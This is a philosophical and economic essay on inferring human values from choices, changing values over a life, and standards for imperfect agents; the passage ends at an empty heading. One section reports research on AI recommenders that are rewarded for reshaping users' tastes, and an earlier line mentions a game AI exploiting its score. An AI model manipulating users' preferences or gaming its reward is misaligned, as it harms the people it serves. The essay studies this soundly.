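Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Any correct explanation of her behaviour, including the true one, contains a planner and a reward function, and applying the planner to the reward function produces her policy. If that step takes 100 bits, no correct explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding the step to it would then give a program for the policy shorter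 than 1,000,000 bits.

The extreme explanations are very close to this limit. Each consists of the policy and a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does". If the instruction takes 100 bits, the explanation is at most 1,000,100 bits long. The true explanation can therefore be at most 200 bits simpler than the extreme ones, a negligible difference in a program of a million bits.

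A believable account of someone's values and biases is probably much longer than the extreme explanations. It has to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. Her policy shows what she pays but not how much of the price is a mistake, so the account has to add that information. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the extreme explanations are among the simplest, but that the believable account is much longer is a conjecture they support with informal arguments.

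Simplicity also can't distinguish the true explanation from its opposite. We can reverse every sign in someone's real reward function, so that she hates whatever she used to love, and then have her planner reverse the signs again before doing anything else. She behaves exactly as before, and the program that describes her is only a few bits longer.

Both results depend on the programming language. We could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character and all its rivals are enormously long, but we would have to know the true explanation already. Counting a program's running time doesn't help either. Nor does requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, because we could use one extreme explanation for half of the situations and another for the rest.

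### What an AI would have to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to know whether an AI could learn what people value by watching them. Programmers often write an AI's goals by hand, sometimes with surprising results. One AI learned to score points in a boat-racing game by going round in circles rather than finishing the race. In inverse reinforcement learning, the AI instead works out a reward function from human behaviour and then tries to maximise it.

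Most AI systems that infer people's values from their choices assume that people are rational apart from random errors, as in a random utility model. If people make the same mistake every time, the AI will conclude that they want the result. But if the AI assumes nothing about how rational people are, it can't rule out any reward function. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues then implies that whatever the AI does, there is some possible set of human values on which it does at least half as badly as possible.

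The AI therefore needs assumptions about people's values or reasoning that nobody could deduce from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they compare the need for them to Hume's point that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". People evidently make such assumptions all the time, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Asking people about their own values doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after reading an argument for one side. A researcher still has to decide whether to believe the first answer or the second.

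Observing someone's thought process might help us infer their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, infer from his confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. If we could see that her decision depended on an estimate from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But identifying that part of her thinking as an estimate of who would win also requires interpretation.

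### What restricting the planner can do

The theorem allows planners that no human could have, so an obvious reply is to restrict them. For example, Owain Evans and colleagues assumed that people have particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated the strength of those biases together with people's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann welcome such work and hope that a few weak assumptions will be enough to infer preferences.

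Suppose we make the weak assumption that the diner orders a better dish more often than a worse one. This excludes the perfectly irrational diner and the one who wants nothing, but allows the rational diner who values ordering aubergine from short menus and noodles from long ones. To exclude her as well, we can assume that the diner cares only about which dish she eats, not what else was on the menu. We can then learn from her orders which dish she prefers, unless her usual choice between two dishes reverses when the menu changes. In that case no ranking satisfies both assumptions, so we have to give up one of them. We can't learn from her orders whether she orders the worse dish more often from some menus or values the dishes differently on different menus.

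In *A Random Rule Model*, Seror (2026) restricts the planner in another way, by assuming that people switch between a few simple rules. Suppose someone chooses between gambles either by the bigger prize or by the better chance of winning. When both rules favour the same gamble, we can't tell from her choice which one she used. When they disagree and she takes the bigger prize 30% of the time, she must be using that rule 30% of the time. Seror proves that, for a known set of rules, we can work out how much she relies on each one relative to the others from her choices across enough different menus. But we can't tell from those choices whether she goes by the bigger prize because she loves big prizes or because it saves effort.

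### What response times add

Even if we accept a random utility model, counting choices may mislead us when we don't know how the errors are distributed. Suppose a diner picks aubergine over noodles on 60 days out of 100. On those days the aubergine seems better by 1 unit of utility, and on the other 40 days the noodles seem better by 2. On average the noodles are ahead by 0.2 units (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1), so in this model she prefers noodles, although she usually orders aubergine. Besides counting choices, researchers can record how long people take to make them.

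In *Time Will Tell* (2021), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed how response times can solve this problem. They assume that people choose faster when one option seems much better than the other. The diner would order noodles quickly and aubergine slowly. Their test counts the choices she makes within a time limit. If she chooses aubergine at least as often as noodles within *every* time limit, she values aubergine at least as highly on average, however her errors are distributed.

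The test works because the choices she makes within a given time are those where one dish seemed better by at least a certain amount. If she passes, then for every such amount, the aubergine is ahead by that much at least as often as the noodles are, so the average difference can't favour the noodles. The diner in the example fails because a short time limit would include her 40 quick orders of noodles and none of her orders of aubergine.

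This improves on counting choices because it replaces a guess about the shape of the errors with an assumption about speed that researchers can test on problems with known answers. It may still fail where something else affects speed, such as habit or the length of the menu. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also still applies. A perverse diner, who always orders the dish she likes less and does so faster the more she dislikes it, would take exactly as long over each order as a diner with the opposite tastes who orders what she likes. To rule her out, we have to assume that people tend to choose what they value.

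The test also recovers only the average difference in utility, which may not be what we mean by a preference. In Bhatia and Loomes's example, the person prefers the certain $5 on 60% of occasions, but the average difference favours the gamble because she prefers it more strongly on the other 40%. If we take her preference to be the one she has most often, she prefers the $5.

### Options that people can't compare

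All these methods assume that a person can compare any two options, at least at the moment of choice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that she may be unable to compare some options. Companies often train AI language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better, without letting them say that they can't compare them. Someone forced to choose may pick at random and later pick the other answer. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to an AI that is trying to learn her values, even though she just can't compare the answers. They propose that the AI should allow for incomplete preferences and keep track of how unsure it is about what she wants, so that it has a reason to leave decisions to her.

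One way to test whether someone can't compare two options is to improve one of them slightly. If a woman is indifferent between two jobs, an extra £100 a year for one of them should settle the matter. If she is still torn, perhaps she can't compare them. But a noisy chooser with large errors would also respond very little to £100, so we may not be able to tell from her choices alone whether she is noisy or unable to compare the jobs. Letting her say "I can't compare these" would help, if we are willing to assume that she knows.

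## Values that change over a life

A researcher who infers a person's values from her choices can account for changes in those values by fitting a new utility function for each decade. The person herself has a harder problem, because she must sometimes choose between lives that will change what she cares about.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Aneri, who can either train as a police officer or work in conservation for her local council. She values conformity a little more than making her own decisions. With her current values, the conservation job would suit her and police work would frustrate her. But she expects that police training would make her value conformity much more, and that she would then like police work.

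| | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri later, if she joins the police | 10 | 1 |
| Aneri later, if she works in conservation | 3 | 5 |

One of Pettigrew's characters is choosing between working in conservation and joining the police. She can't maximise expected utility until she decides which utilities to use, because her present ones favour conservation and the ones she would have as a police officer favour the police. Asking which choice she will be glad of doesn't help, because she will later prefer whichever job she takes. Another character, Cheragh, would regret either choice. Writing her novel would raise her literary standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

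A behaviourist might deny that there is a problem. If Aneri's utilities only summarise her choices, they already include whatever weight she gives to her future values. Pettigrew treats utilities as states of mind, so he distinguishes between what Aneri values at a given time and the utilities she should use to decide. He asks how those utilities should depend on her values at different times.

### Whether her values really change

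What Pettigrew calls the Unchanging Utility Solution holds that a person's fundamental values don't change over a life. Suppose you like lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and on Monday a friend offers to bring you some on Friday. You should ask for chocolate. You value the pleasure of eating equally on both days, and only the flavour that gives you that pleasure has changed. Stigler and Becker explained a growing love of music in much the same way. Aneri might always want to have, at each moment, what she approves of at that moment. She should then judge each moment of a career by the values she will have at that moment, and join the police.

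Pettigrew accepts this reasoning for ice cream but not for careers. He imagines a writer who, while working on a novel, longs to have finished one, but who will stop caring about that as soon as she has. She never gets what she wants while she wants it, yet writing the book seems perfectly reasonable. The solution also makes it too easy to abandon one's values, because Aneri would have to accept any change in herself, however great, that left her slightly better satisfied.

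According to the One True Utility Solution, by contrast, some things are objectively more valuable than others, and people change their opinions about which ones. Blandine used to want above all to play in a band and now wants to study physics. Suppose she was once 90% confident that a musician's life is worth 10 and 10% confident that it is worth 2. Her utility for it was then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. If her confidence that it is worth 10 falls to 10%, her utility falls to 2.8, though its true value hasn't changed.

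Choosing for a later self then means deciding how far to trust her opinions. If you know that better information will make you 70% confident of rain tomorrow, you should be 70% confident already. If you have just eaten magic mushrooms and expect to be sure in ten minutes that you are floating in space, you should ignore that opinion. Other cases fall in between. Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec imagine ten people who judge the same evidence. Nine always reach the right answer and one the wrong answer, but nobody can predict which one will be wrong. If you are one of the ten, you start out 90% confident in your answer. If you then ask one of the others and she disagrees, your confidence should drop to 50%, because exactly one of you is wrong and it is equally likely to be either. The same reasoning would apply if the other nine were your own future selves.

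Pettigrew objects that this solution requires too many objective facts. Most people agree that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but it is much harder to believe that there is one correct answer for everybody about exactly how much better independence is than conformity.

Pettigrew also considers letting people's preferences about their own preferences decide. Giang is serious about everything and would like to care a little more about frivolity, so perhaps he should spend time with a friend who does. This may be good advice for Giang, but if joining the police changes Aneri's values, it may also lead her to approve of the new ones. And when someone's values conflict with the values she wishes she had, Pettigrew sees no general reason for her to give up the values she has.

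### Testing Aronowitz's comparison

Aronowitz finds the same dispute between the structural and dispositional models here. She pairs the One True Utility Solution with the structural model because both hold that a person's values are constant but something keeps the person from seeing them clearly. She pairs the Unchanging Utility Solution with the dispositional model because a person may have the same dispositions throughout life and behave differently as circumstances change.

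The comparison with the structural model works for some of the three forms of rationality. Blandine chooses as well as she can given what she believes, and she may still choose the less valuable life. However, the diner's hidden ranking of noodles and aubergine belongs only to the diner, whereas in Pettigrew's version the fixed values that Blandine can't see clearly are facts about what is valuable. She could in principle learn these facts from someone else, and her own values change as her opinions do.

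Aronowitz describes people as learning what they really want, which better fits a different view, that each person has her own fixed values and gradually discovers them. This view avoids Pettigrew's objection, since different people can have different true values. But it has trouble with Aneri, who as a police officer would conclude that police work had always been right for her, and as a conservation officer would conclude the opposite. Her fixed values can't support both conclusions, so in at least one of the two jobs she would be mistaking a change in her values for a discovery about them.

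The other pairing is looser. Someone who wants lemon on Mondays and chocolate on Fridays always chooses what she prefers, like the dispositional agent. But her ranking is consistent once each option's description includes the day, and the account involves no sampling or noise. She has a disposition only in the everyday sense in which salt is disposed to dissolve in water. Aronowitz mentions another dispositional view, on which people in very different circumstances have different values, but that view leaves Aneri with her original problem.

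The structural and dispositional diners order the same dishes, but Pettigrew's two solutions can also differ in which job they recommend to Aneri. On the Unchanging Utility Solution, she should join the police. On the One True Utility Solution, she should take whichever job she now thinks is objectively better, taking her later opinions into account as evidence.

### A weighted average of one's selves

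Pettigrew's own answer is to treat Aneri's decision as a group decision. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a shorter account of the theory, he describes a person as a collective of selves with different values. He proposes that Aneri take a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves, then maximise expected utility in the usual way.

Suppose Aneri ignores her past and gives her present self a weight of w, which leaves 1 − w for her future self. Joining the police scores 3w + 10(1 − w). The conservation job scores 5 whatever the weights are, because it wouldn't change her values.

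| Weight on her present self | Police | Conservation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 5 | Police |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 | Police |

The two jobs tie when w is 5/7, or about 0.71. Each job is judged only by the selves who would exist if she took it, so the sum leaves out the value of 1 she would give conservation work as a police officer.

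Aneri averages her utilities in this way but not her credences. All her selves want their credences to be accurate, so she can treat what she knows of the others' opinions as evidence and then rely on her present credences. According to Pettigrew, utilities have no such common target. When you decide for a group, the others can complain that you were unfair if you use only your own values, but not if you use your own best estimate of the facts.

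Pettigrew suggests reasons for giving a self more weight, such as having benefited from her sacrifices, sharing many of her memories, or having similar values, but he doesn't prescribe exact weights. This makes his theory flexible, but it also means two people who accept it can give Aneri opposite advice.

A rival view gives no special weight to what a person values now. Krister Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it had you never led it. By that standard, life as a police officer would be better for Aneri. She could accept this and still refuse to join the police, since people care about more than their own well-being.

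### Whether the selves can be added up

The average makes sense only if all the utilities are on the same scale. Suppose we halve the police officer's utilities, so that 10 and 1 become 5 and 0.5. The new numbers describe the same preferences, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. But police work now scores 5 − 2w, which is below 5 unless Aneri gives her present self no weight.

Pettigrew replies that the strength of a desire is a real quantity. People who want something more are more disappointed when they miss it and will take greater risks to get it. But the risks a self takes show only how strongly she wants one thing compared with other things she wants. To compare two selves, we also need something that links their scales. Pettigrew considers using a pair of outcomes whose difference in value is the same for both selves. If Aneri has always cared equally about avoiding a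 broken leg, for instance, the difference in value between a broken leg and a healthy one could serve as the common unit. This method is sensible as long as some of her values stay the same, but it becomes harder to apply the more thoroughly a person changes.

Matthias Hild raised a more technical problem, which is that averaging people's utilities can give different results depending on how finely we describe the options. Maura and Noni can stay at home, which both value at 0, or see a film called *Washington*, which may be about the president or about politics in the city. Maura would value a film about the president at 3 and one about city politics at −5. Noni's utilities are the reverse. Each is 75% confident that the film is the kind she likes, so each values going at 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1. The average is also 1, so they should go. But if we first average their utilities for each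 kind of film, both kinds come out at (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and they should stay at home.

The same contradiction can arise for two selves whose beliefs and values both differ. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe the options in so much detail that no further detail would matter to any of the selves. That removes the contradiction, but it brings back one of the ideal agent's more demanding features, the ability to list everything that might matter to her. A person who doesn't yet know what she will care about can hardly do this.

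### Paying for a change of mind

Aneri would naturally give most weight to the self making the decision. The weights will therefore shift as she gets older, and so will her preferences. When she joins the police, she may prefer a future post with some independence, but ten years later she may prefer one with less independence.

Anyone whose preferences switch like this can lose money, like the victim of a money pump. Suppose a friend has spare tickets for two musicals tonight, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton* and pay a little for that ticket. By the afternoon you prefer *In the Heights* and pay a little more to swap, though you could have had that ticket for nothing. Arif Ahmed uses this kind of argument against the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought it reasonable to care less about your distant future selves because you have less in common with them.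 Memories of what you did a minute ago fade quickly, while those that survive a year tend to last. If your concern for your future selves depends on how much you share with them, it will fall steeply over the next hour but hardly at all between a year from now and an hour after that. When that later hour arrives, you will make a different trade-off from the one you planned.

Pettigrew accepts that people who follow Parfit's view or his own can lose money in this way, but denies that this makes them irrational. He contrasts preferences with credences. If someone's credences are incoherent, some coherent ones would serve her better on average over all the bets she might face, because a single utility function measures how well each bet turns out. No such measure exists for the two tickets. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have saved money but chosen the worse show by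 the standards you had that morning.

This is a good defence of having preferences that change, but a weaker one of paying for the *Hamilton* ticket when you already foresee wanting to swap it.

Aneri could avoid the problem by giving all her selves equal weight throughout her life, but Pettigrew thinks this would have worse results. Suppose someone lives under an oppressive government. She and her past self give life under it a utility of 2. She could work for reform, which would bring about a society that all her selves value at 6, or she could train herself to love the government, after which she would value life under it at 18. With equal weights, reform scores 6 and learning to love the government scores (2 + 2 + 18)/3, or about 7.3.

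One reply is to give no weight to selves with monstrous values. Pettigrew adds that people should give less weight to selves whose relevant values are further from their present ones. In this example, reform wins as long as the future self's weight is below 1/4. He argues that such a rule also stops a future self from winning just by having more extreme desires, since her weight falls as her values move away. But this works only if her weight falls fast enough. If her utility rises from 18 to 34, for instance, she wins with any weight above 1/8, so a rule that reduced her weight only slightly would still let her win. Pettigrew gives no independent reason why the weight should fall at the rate his conclusion needs.

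### Whether the police change people

How often people face Aneri's problem depends on how much their choices change them. Pettigrew cites psychological research to show that police training gives people new values, but the research supports this less clearly than he suggests. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues followed new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new situation soon after they entered it, which suggests they had chosen it partly for that reason. The evidence that values adapted afterwards was clearest among the migrants, whose lives had changed in the most ways.

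Aneri is therefore a somewhat unusual recruit, and emigration might be a better example. But the form of the change Pettigrew describes is realistic. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reports four longitudinal studies which found that when people's values change, conflicting ones tend to move in opposite directions. Someone who comes to care more about conformity will probably come to care less about independence.

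### Planning around one's later self

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked what people should do if they can foresee that they won't stick to their plans. Suppose a woman values anything she will get after today at half of what it would be worth to her today. On Monday she receives a box of chocolate. It will contain two blocks if she opens it on Thursday, or three if she waits until Friday. On Monday the two options are worth 1 and 1.5 to her, so she plans to wait. On Thursday, two blocks now are worth 2 and three tomorrow are worth 1.5, so she opens the box.

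If she doesn't see this coming, she will make a new plan every day and keep none of them. If she does, Strotz thought she could bind herself, for example by giving the box to a friend until Friday. If she can't do that, he thought she should choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Suppose that on Monday a shop offers to exchange her box for a locked one that opens on Friday and contains only two and a half blocks. She should accept, because the locked box is worth 1.25 to her on Monday, while the original, which she knows she will open on Thursday, is worth only 1.

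A person can use Strotz's method to get what she wants now despite her later self, but the method doesn't establish whether she is entitled to. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and makes his wife promise never to cancel it, even if he asks her to. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thought she should refuse, as if she had made the promise to someone other than the man who now wants to release her from it.

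Pettigrew reaches a similar verdict about Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. Suppose the commitment is worth 8 to him now and 3 at retirement, and keeping the money is worth 4 now and 9 at retirement. He should make the commitment if he gives his present self more than 0.6 of the total weight. If he weights both selves equally, he should keep the money. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew notes that philosophers have hardly considered what changing values mean for a person's autonomy, which is partly what is at stake when someone restricts her own future choices.

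### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people facing some of the largest decisions don't know what their utilities will be. Someone who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room can't know what it is like to see red, however much physics she learns. Paul thinks that becoming a parent is similar for many people. How much you would value it depends partly on what it is like, and you can't know that until you have a child, so you can't work out the expected utility of having one.

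Pettigrew replies that you can treat your own utility as one more thing you are unsure about. Suppose 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If you have no reason to think that you differ from them, its expected utility for you is

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If staying childless is worth 0 to you, you should narrowly decide against having a child.

Paul objects that choosing this way would alienate a person from her decision, because she would be relying on data about other people instead of her own point of view. Paul suggests that the person ask instead whether she wants to *discover* what being a parent is like. Pettigrew answers that the statistics are evidence about the person's own values, so using them is different from copying the majority's moral opinions. He adds that deciding only by how much she values discovery would leave out nearly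 everything else that matters about having a child.

The philosopher Sarah Moss objects on different grounds that your credences may not count as knowledge, because you can't rule out that people more like you, such as adoptive parents or parents with your kind of friends, have very different experiences. As Pettigrew notes, this difficulty isn't limited to new experiences. A doctor who knows that a treatment cures 98% of patients can't be sure that the figure holds for patients like hers.

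I find Pettigrew's reply persuasive about ignorance, but it doesn't address how parenthood also changes a person's values. The parents who report a 10 may have valued children much less before having any. Their ratings can help someone estimate how satisfied she would be as a parent, but she still has to decide how much weight to give her future self. She may also mind the risk of becoming someone she now dislikes, and a survey of contented parents would not reveal that risk.

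### Whether choosing changes what people like

Smaller choices may also change people's values. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let each of them choose between two, and asked them to rate the products again. On average, they rated the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists took this to show that people come to like what they have chosen.

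M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that the same result would appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose a woman values a toaster at 7 and a kettle at 5, but rates them imprecisely and happens to give both a 6. She will probably choose the toaster. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 7 and 5, so the gap will seem to have grown by two points. This explanation is a small structural model in which values are stable and ratings are noisy. To test it, Chen and Risen had some people rate everything twice before choosing. Their ratings also moved towards the options they later picked, before any choice could have changed their preferences.

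Other experiments removed the connection between the choice and what people already liked. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan told participants that they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to read. In fact the screen showed meaningless symbols, so the choices could not reveal any preference. Afterwards, people still gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then showed them the other face as if they had picked it. Many did not notice, and people became more likely to pick that face later. In 2021 Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined the results of studies that avoid Chen and Risen's problem, and they still found an effect.

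Choosing seems to change preferences, though some of the change in the early experiments was noise. The experiments concern mild preferences over short periods, and they don't show that choosing a career would have a similar effect. If it did, Aneri's satisfaction with her job would be weak evidence that she had chosen well, since she might have grown to like either job partly because she chose it.

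### When a machine influences the values it serves

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and co-authors, 2024) studies AI systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In its model, a person's reward function can change over time, and the system's actions can affect how it changes.

Suppose a video service can show a viewer either documentaries or angry political clips every week. She now values a week of documentaries at 5 and a week of clips at 3, but after one week of clips she would value each further week of them at 10. Over ten weeks, the satisfaction she reports would total 50 with documentaries and 3 + 9 × 10 = 93 with clips. By her present values, the clips would be worth 30. If the designers of the service's recommendation system assume that her tastes are fixed and train it to maximise her total reported satisfaction,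 they will reward it for changing her tastes.

Designers can reduce this incentive by having the system consider only the coming week, in which case it would show documentaries. But Carroll and co-authors compared eight ways of defining what such a system should aim for and found that each either allowed influence that people may not want or made the system too cautious. For instance, a service that always went by the viewer's original tastes would have no reason to change them for the worse, but it would also never introduce her to difficult music that she would dislike for a month and then love.

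## What standard an imperfect agent should meet

Pettigrew tells Aneri to average the utilities of her different selves and then maximise expected utility in the usual way. Like everyone else, she can't always maximise, so we need some other way to judge whether she chose well or badly.

One proposal is that an imperfect agent should come as close to the ideal as she can. Another is that she should think in the best way her brain allows. Some psychologists would require only that her rules of thumb work in the world she lives in, and some philosophers think that imperfect agents need norms of their own. The same person can meet one of these standards and fail another.

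### Getting closer to the ideal

Staffel (2018) argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. If so, people who can never be fully coherent still have a reason to become less incoherent. They would have no such reason if the benefits of coherence were all or nothing, as when the runner-up for a dream job gets nothing for coming close (an example that *Settling the Unsettled* takes from her book).

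One way to measure an agent's incoherence is by how much she is sure to lose to a Dutch book. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would pay 60p for each of two bets, only one of which will pay out £1, so she is sure to lose 20p. If she lowers both credences to 0.55, she loses only 10p.

Her accuracy improves too. The Brier score is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better. When both her credences are 0.6, her score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains.

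| Credence in rain and in no rain | Sure loss on two £1 bets | Brier score, wet or dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 each | 20p | 0.52 |
| 0.55 each | 10p | 0.505 |
| 0.5 each | 0 | 0.5 |

Glauber De Bona and Staffel proved in 2017 that this holds for a wide class of accuracy measures. Anyone who moves her credences straight towards the nearest coherent ones becomes less incoherent and is certain to become more accurate. Other ways of becoming coherent don't guarantee greater accuracy. If the walker jumped to 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain, she would be coherent, but on a wet day her score would be 1.62.

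Zynda, in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality* (1996), argued that an ideal can matter to people who will never reach it, if we can make sense of better and worse approximations. His example was a machinist making a cylindrical part to a specification. No lathe can turn a perfect cylinder, but rounder parts generally work better, so the specification still gives the machinist something to aim for. Credences that are closer to coherent, however, may not generally be better.

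### When a partial correction makes things worse

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described the problem of second best. If an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may make things worse. Similarly, correcting one of a person's mistakes may make their choices worse if other mistakes remain.

Suppose the walker has her original utilities (5 with the umbrella, 10 dry without it, 0 soaked) and the chance of rain is 0.6, but she makes two mistakes. She thinks the chance of rain is 0.4, and she expects a soaking to be worth −4 rather than 0.

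| Her mistakes | What she thinks leaving the umbrella is worth | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × 10 = 4.4 | Takes it |
| Only the low credence | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Leaves it |
| Neither | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 | Takes it |

As long as she makes both mistakes, they happen to cancel out. If a friend convinces her that getting wet isn't so bad, she will leave the umbrella at home, which lowers her real expected utility from 5 to 4.

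Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* raises a related problem for Staffel. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, as it should be, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Moving towards them reduces his losses to a Dutch book and is certain to improve his Brier score, which falls from 0.68 to 0.5.

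Now suppose Joshua must choose between a cautious option, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and a bold one, which pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. By the real chances, the bold option is worth 4.6 and the cautious one 3.8. If he decides by his credence in heads, moving towards 0.5 and 0.5 makes him switch from the bold option to the cautious one once that credence passes 1/3. If he decides by his credence in tails, he takes the cautious option throughout, because he would take the bold one only if that credence passed 2/3. So the move can make this choice worse but not better. He should keep his credence in heads as it is and raise his credence in tails to 0.8.

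Staffel recommends the direct route only for someone with no other information about the coin, and doesn't claim to give general advice on becoming more coherent. Konek's deeper objection is that losses to a Dutch book are a poor measure of how useful credences are. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, but the forecaster's credences lead to better decisions. Konek would instead score credences by how well they guide choices. He argues that if this score is similar enough to the score for accuracy, some route towards coherence is certain to improve both.

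A person may also go wrong by copying only part of what an ideal agent would do. Morton (2005), reviewing Paul Weirich's book *Realistic Decision Theory*, warns that an ideal theory can require a step that people can manage but that turns out badly without later steps that are too hard for them. For example, suppose a credit card comes with a £100 gift and costs nothing if you pay it off every month. An ideal agent would take the card, but someone who will forget to pay and run up £150 in charges should turn it down.

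Weirich's rule is that people with limited powers should make a reasonable effort to correct their mistakes and then maximise utility. But if the walker can correct her dread of getting soaked and not her credence in rain, this rule requires her to leave the umbrella behind. Weirich can call that decision rational given her beliefs, though her choice before the correction was better. Morton also doubts that people can tell which of their mistakes they could correct, or what correcting them would take.

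Approximating the ideal is safest for an agent who can correct all her relevant mistakes together, or who has evidence about which changes would help. Otherwise, she can't assume that each correction will improve her choices.

### The best program for the machine

We could compare whole ways of thinking instead of correcting one mistake at a time. Russell and Subramanian did this for computers in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They pointed out that a chess program that is certain to find the right move can still be useless if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long.

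One proposed standard, bounded optimality, is defined for a machine M, a set of environments E with a probability for each, and a utility function that scores what happens. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on M in E. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher V than its own program. Only a finite number of chess programs fit into eight megabytes, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. The standard makes sense even though nobody knows which program that is.

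A slower, more accurate method is not always better by this standard. Suppose a mail-sorting machine can read an address in three ways, and gets no credit for a letter if the next one arrives before the machine has finished.

| Method | Time | Average reward if it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the next letter always arrives after eight seconds, the machine should use the slow method. But if the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, the slow method finishes in time in only 30% of cases and earns an average of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium method finishes in time in half of cases and earns an average of 0.25.

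One objection is that finding the best program also takes computation. Good ran into this difficulty when he proposed that agents maximise expected utility after allowing for the cost of deliberation. An agent who works out how much to think about each decision has a second problem, which may well be harder than the first. If she then works out how much to think about that problem, she has a third. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by judging programs instead of separate acts of deliberation. The agent only has to run its program. A good program has to come from the agent's designer or, in people, from evolution, teaching and practice.

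This reply works if bounded optimality is a standard for judging agents. It doesn't help someone who wants advice on how to think, since she would have to search for the best program herself. It also doesn't help a psychologist who wants to measure how close people come to the standard, because nobody knows the best program for a human brain. Russell and Subramanian found optimal programs only for very simple machines, which run a few fixed procedures one after another.

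They also define a looser standard, which allows a program a faster machine than its rivals. A program meets it if some fixed speed-up would let it do at least as well as any rival in every sufficiently complex environment. They describe a program that uses three procedures like those in the table and makes no assumption about when the deadline will come. On a machine four times as fast, this program beats the best program for a deadline that falls at a random moment in the first ten seconds.

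### Counting the cost of thought

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar standard to people, which they call resource rationality. They consider all the mental procedures that a brain could run, and count the best one as the one with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

in the environment the person lives in. Vul and colleagues' argument for deciding after one sample has this form. The standard can even favour incoherent choices. Amos Tversky wrote in 1969, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality quotes, that a method that violates transitivity may prove superior once we take into account how difficult the options are to evaluate.

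Critics make the same complaint about the burden of calculating as about other mental limits, that a researcher who can set it freely can excuse any behaviour. Suppose a careful calculation would earn a woman £4 more than a guess, and she guesses. The researcher can say that avoiding the effort was worth £5 to her, but this explains nothing if her guess is the only evidence for the £5.

Explaining a person's guess by the cost of calculating stops being empty when the researcher has to use the same cost elsewhere. A woman whose cost is £5 should calculate if the gain from doing so rises to £12. If she still guesses, her cost must be more than £12. But if she willingly does equally hard sums in another task for £8, no single cost fits both choices, and the researcher has to admit that she made a mistake somewhere. The charge of emptiness is therefore fair against an account that invents a new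 cost for each failure, but not against one that uses costs measured in some tasks to predict choices in others.

### Rules that work where people use them

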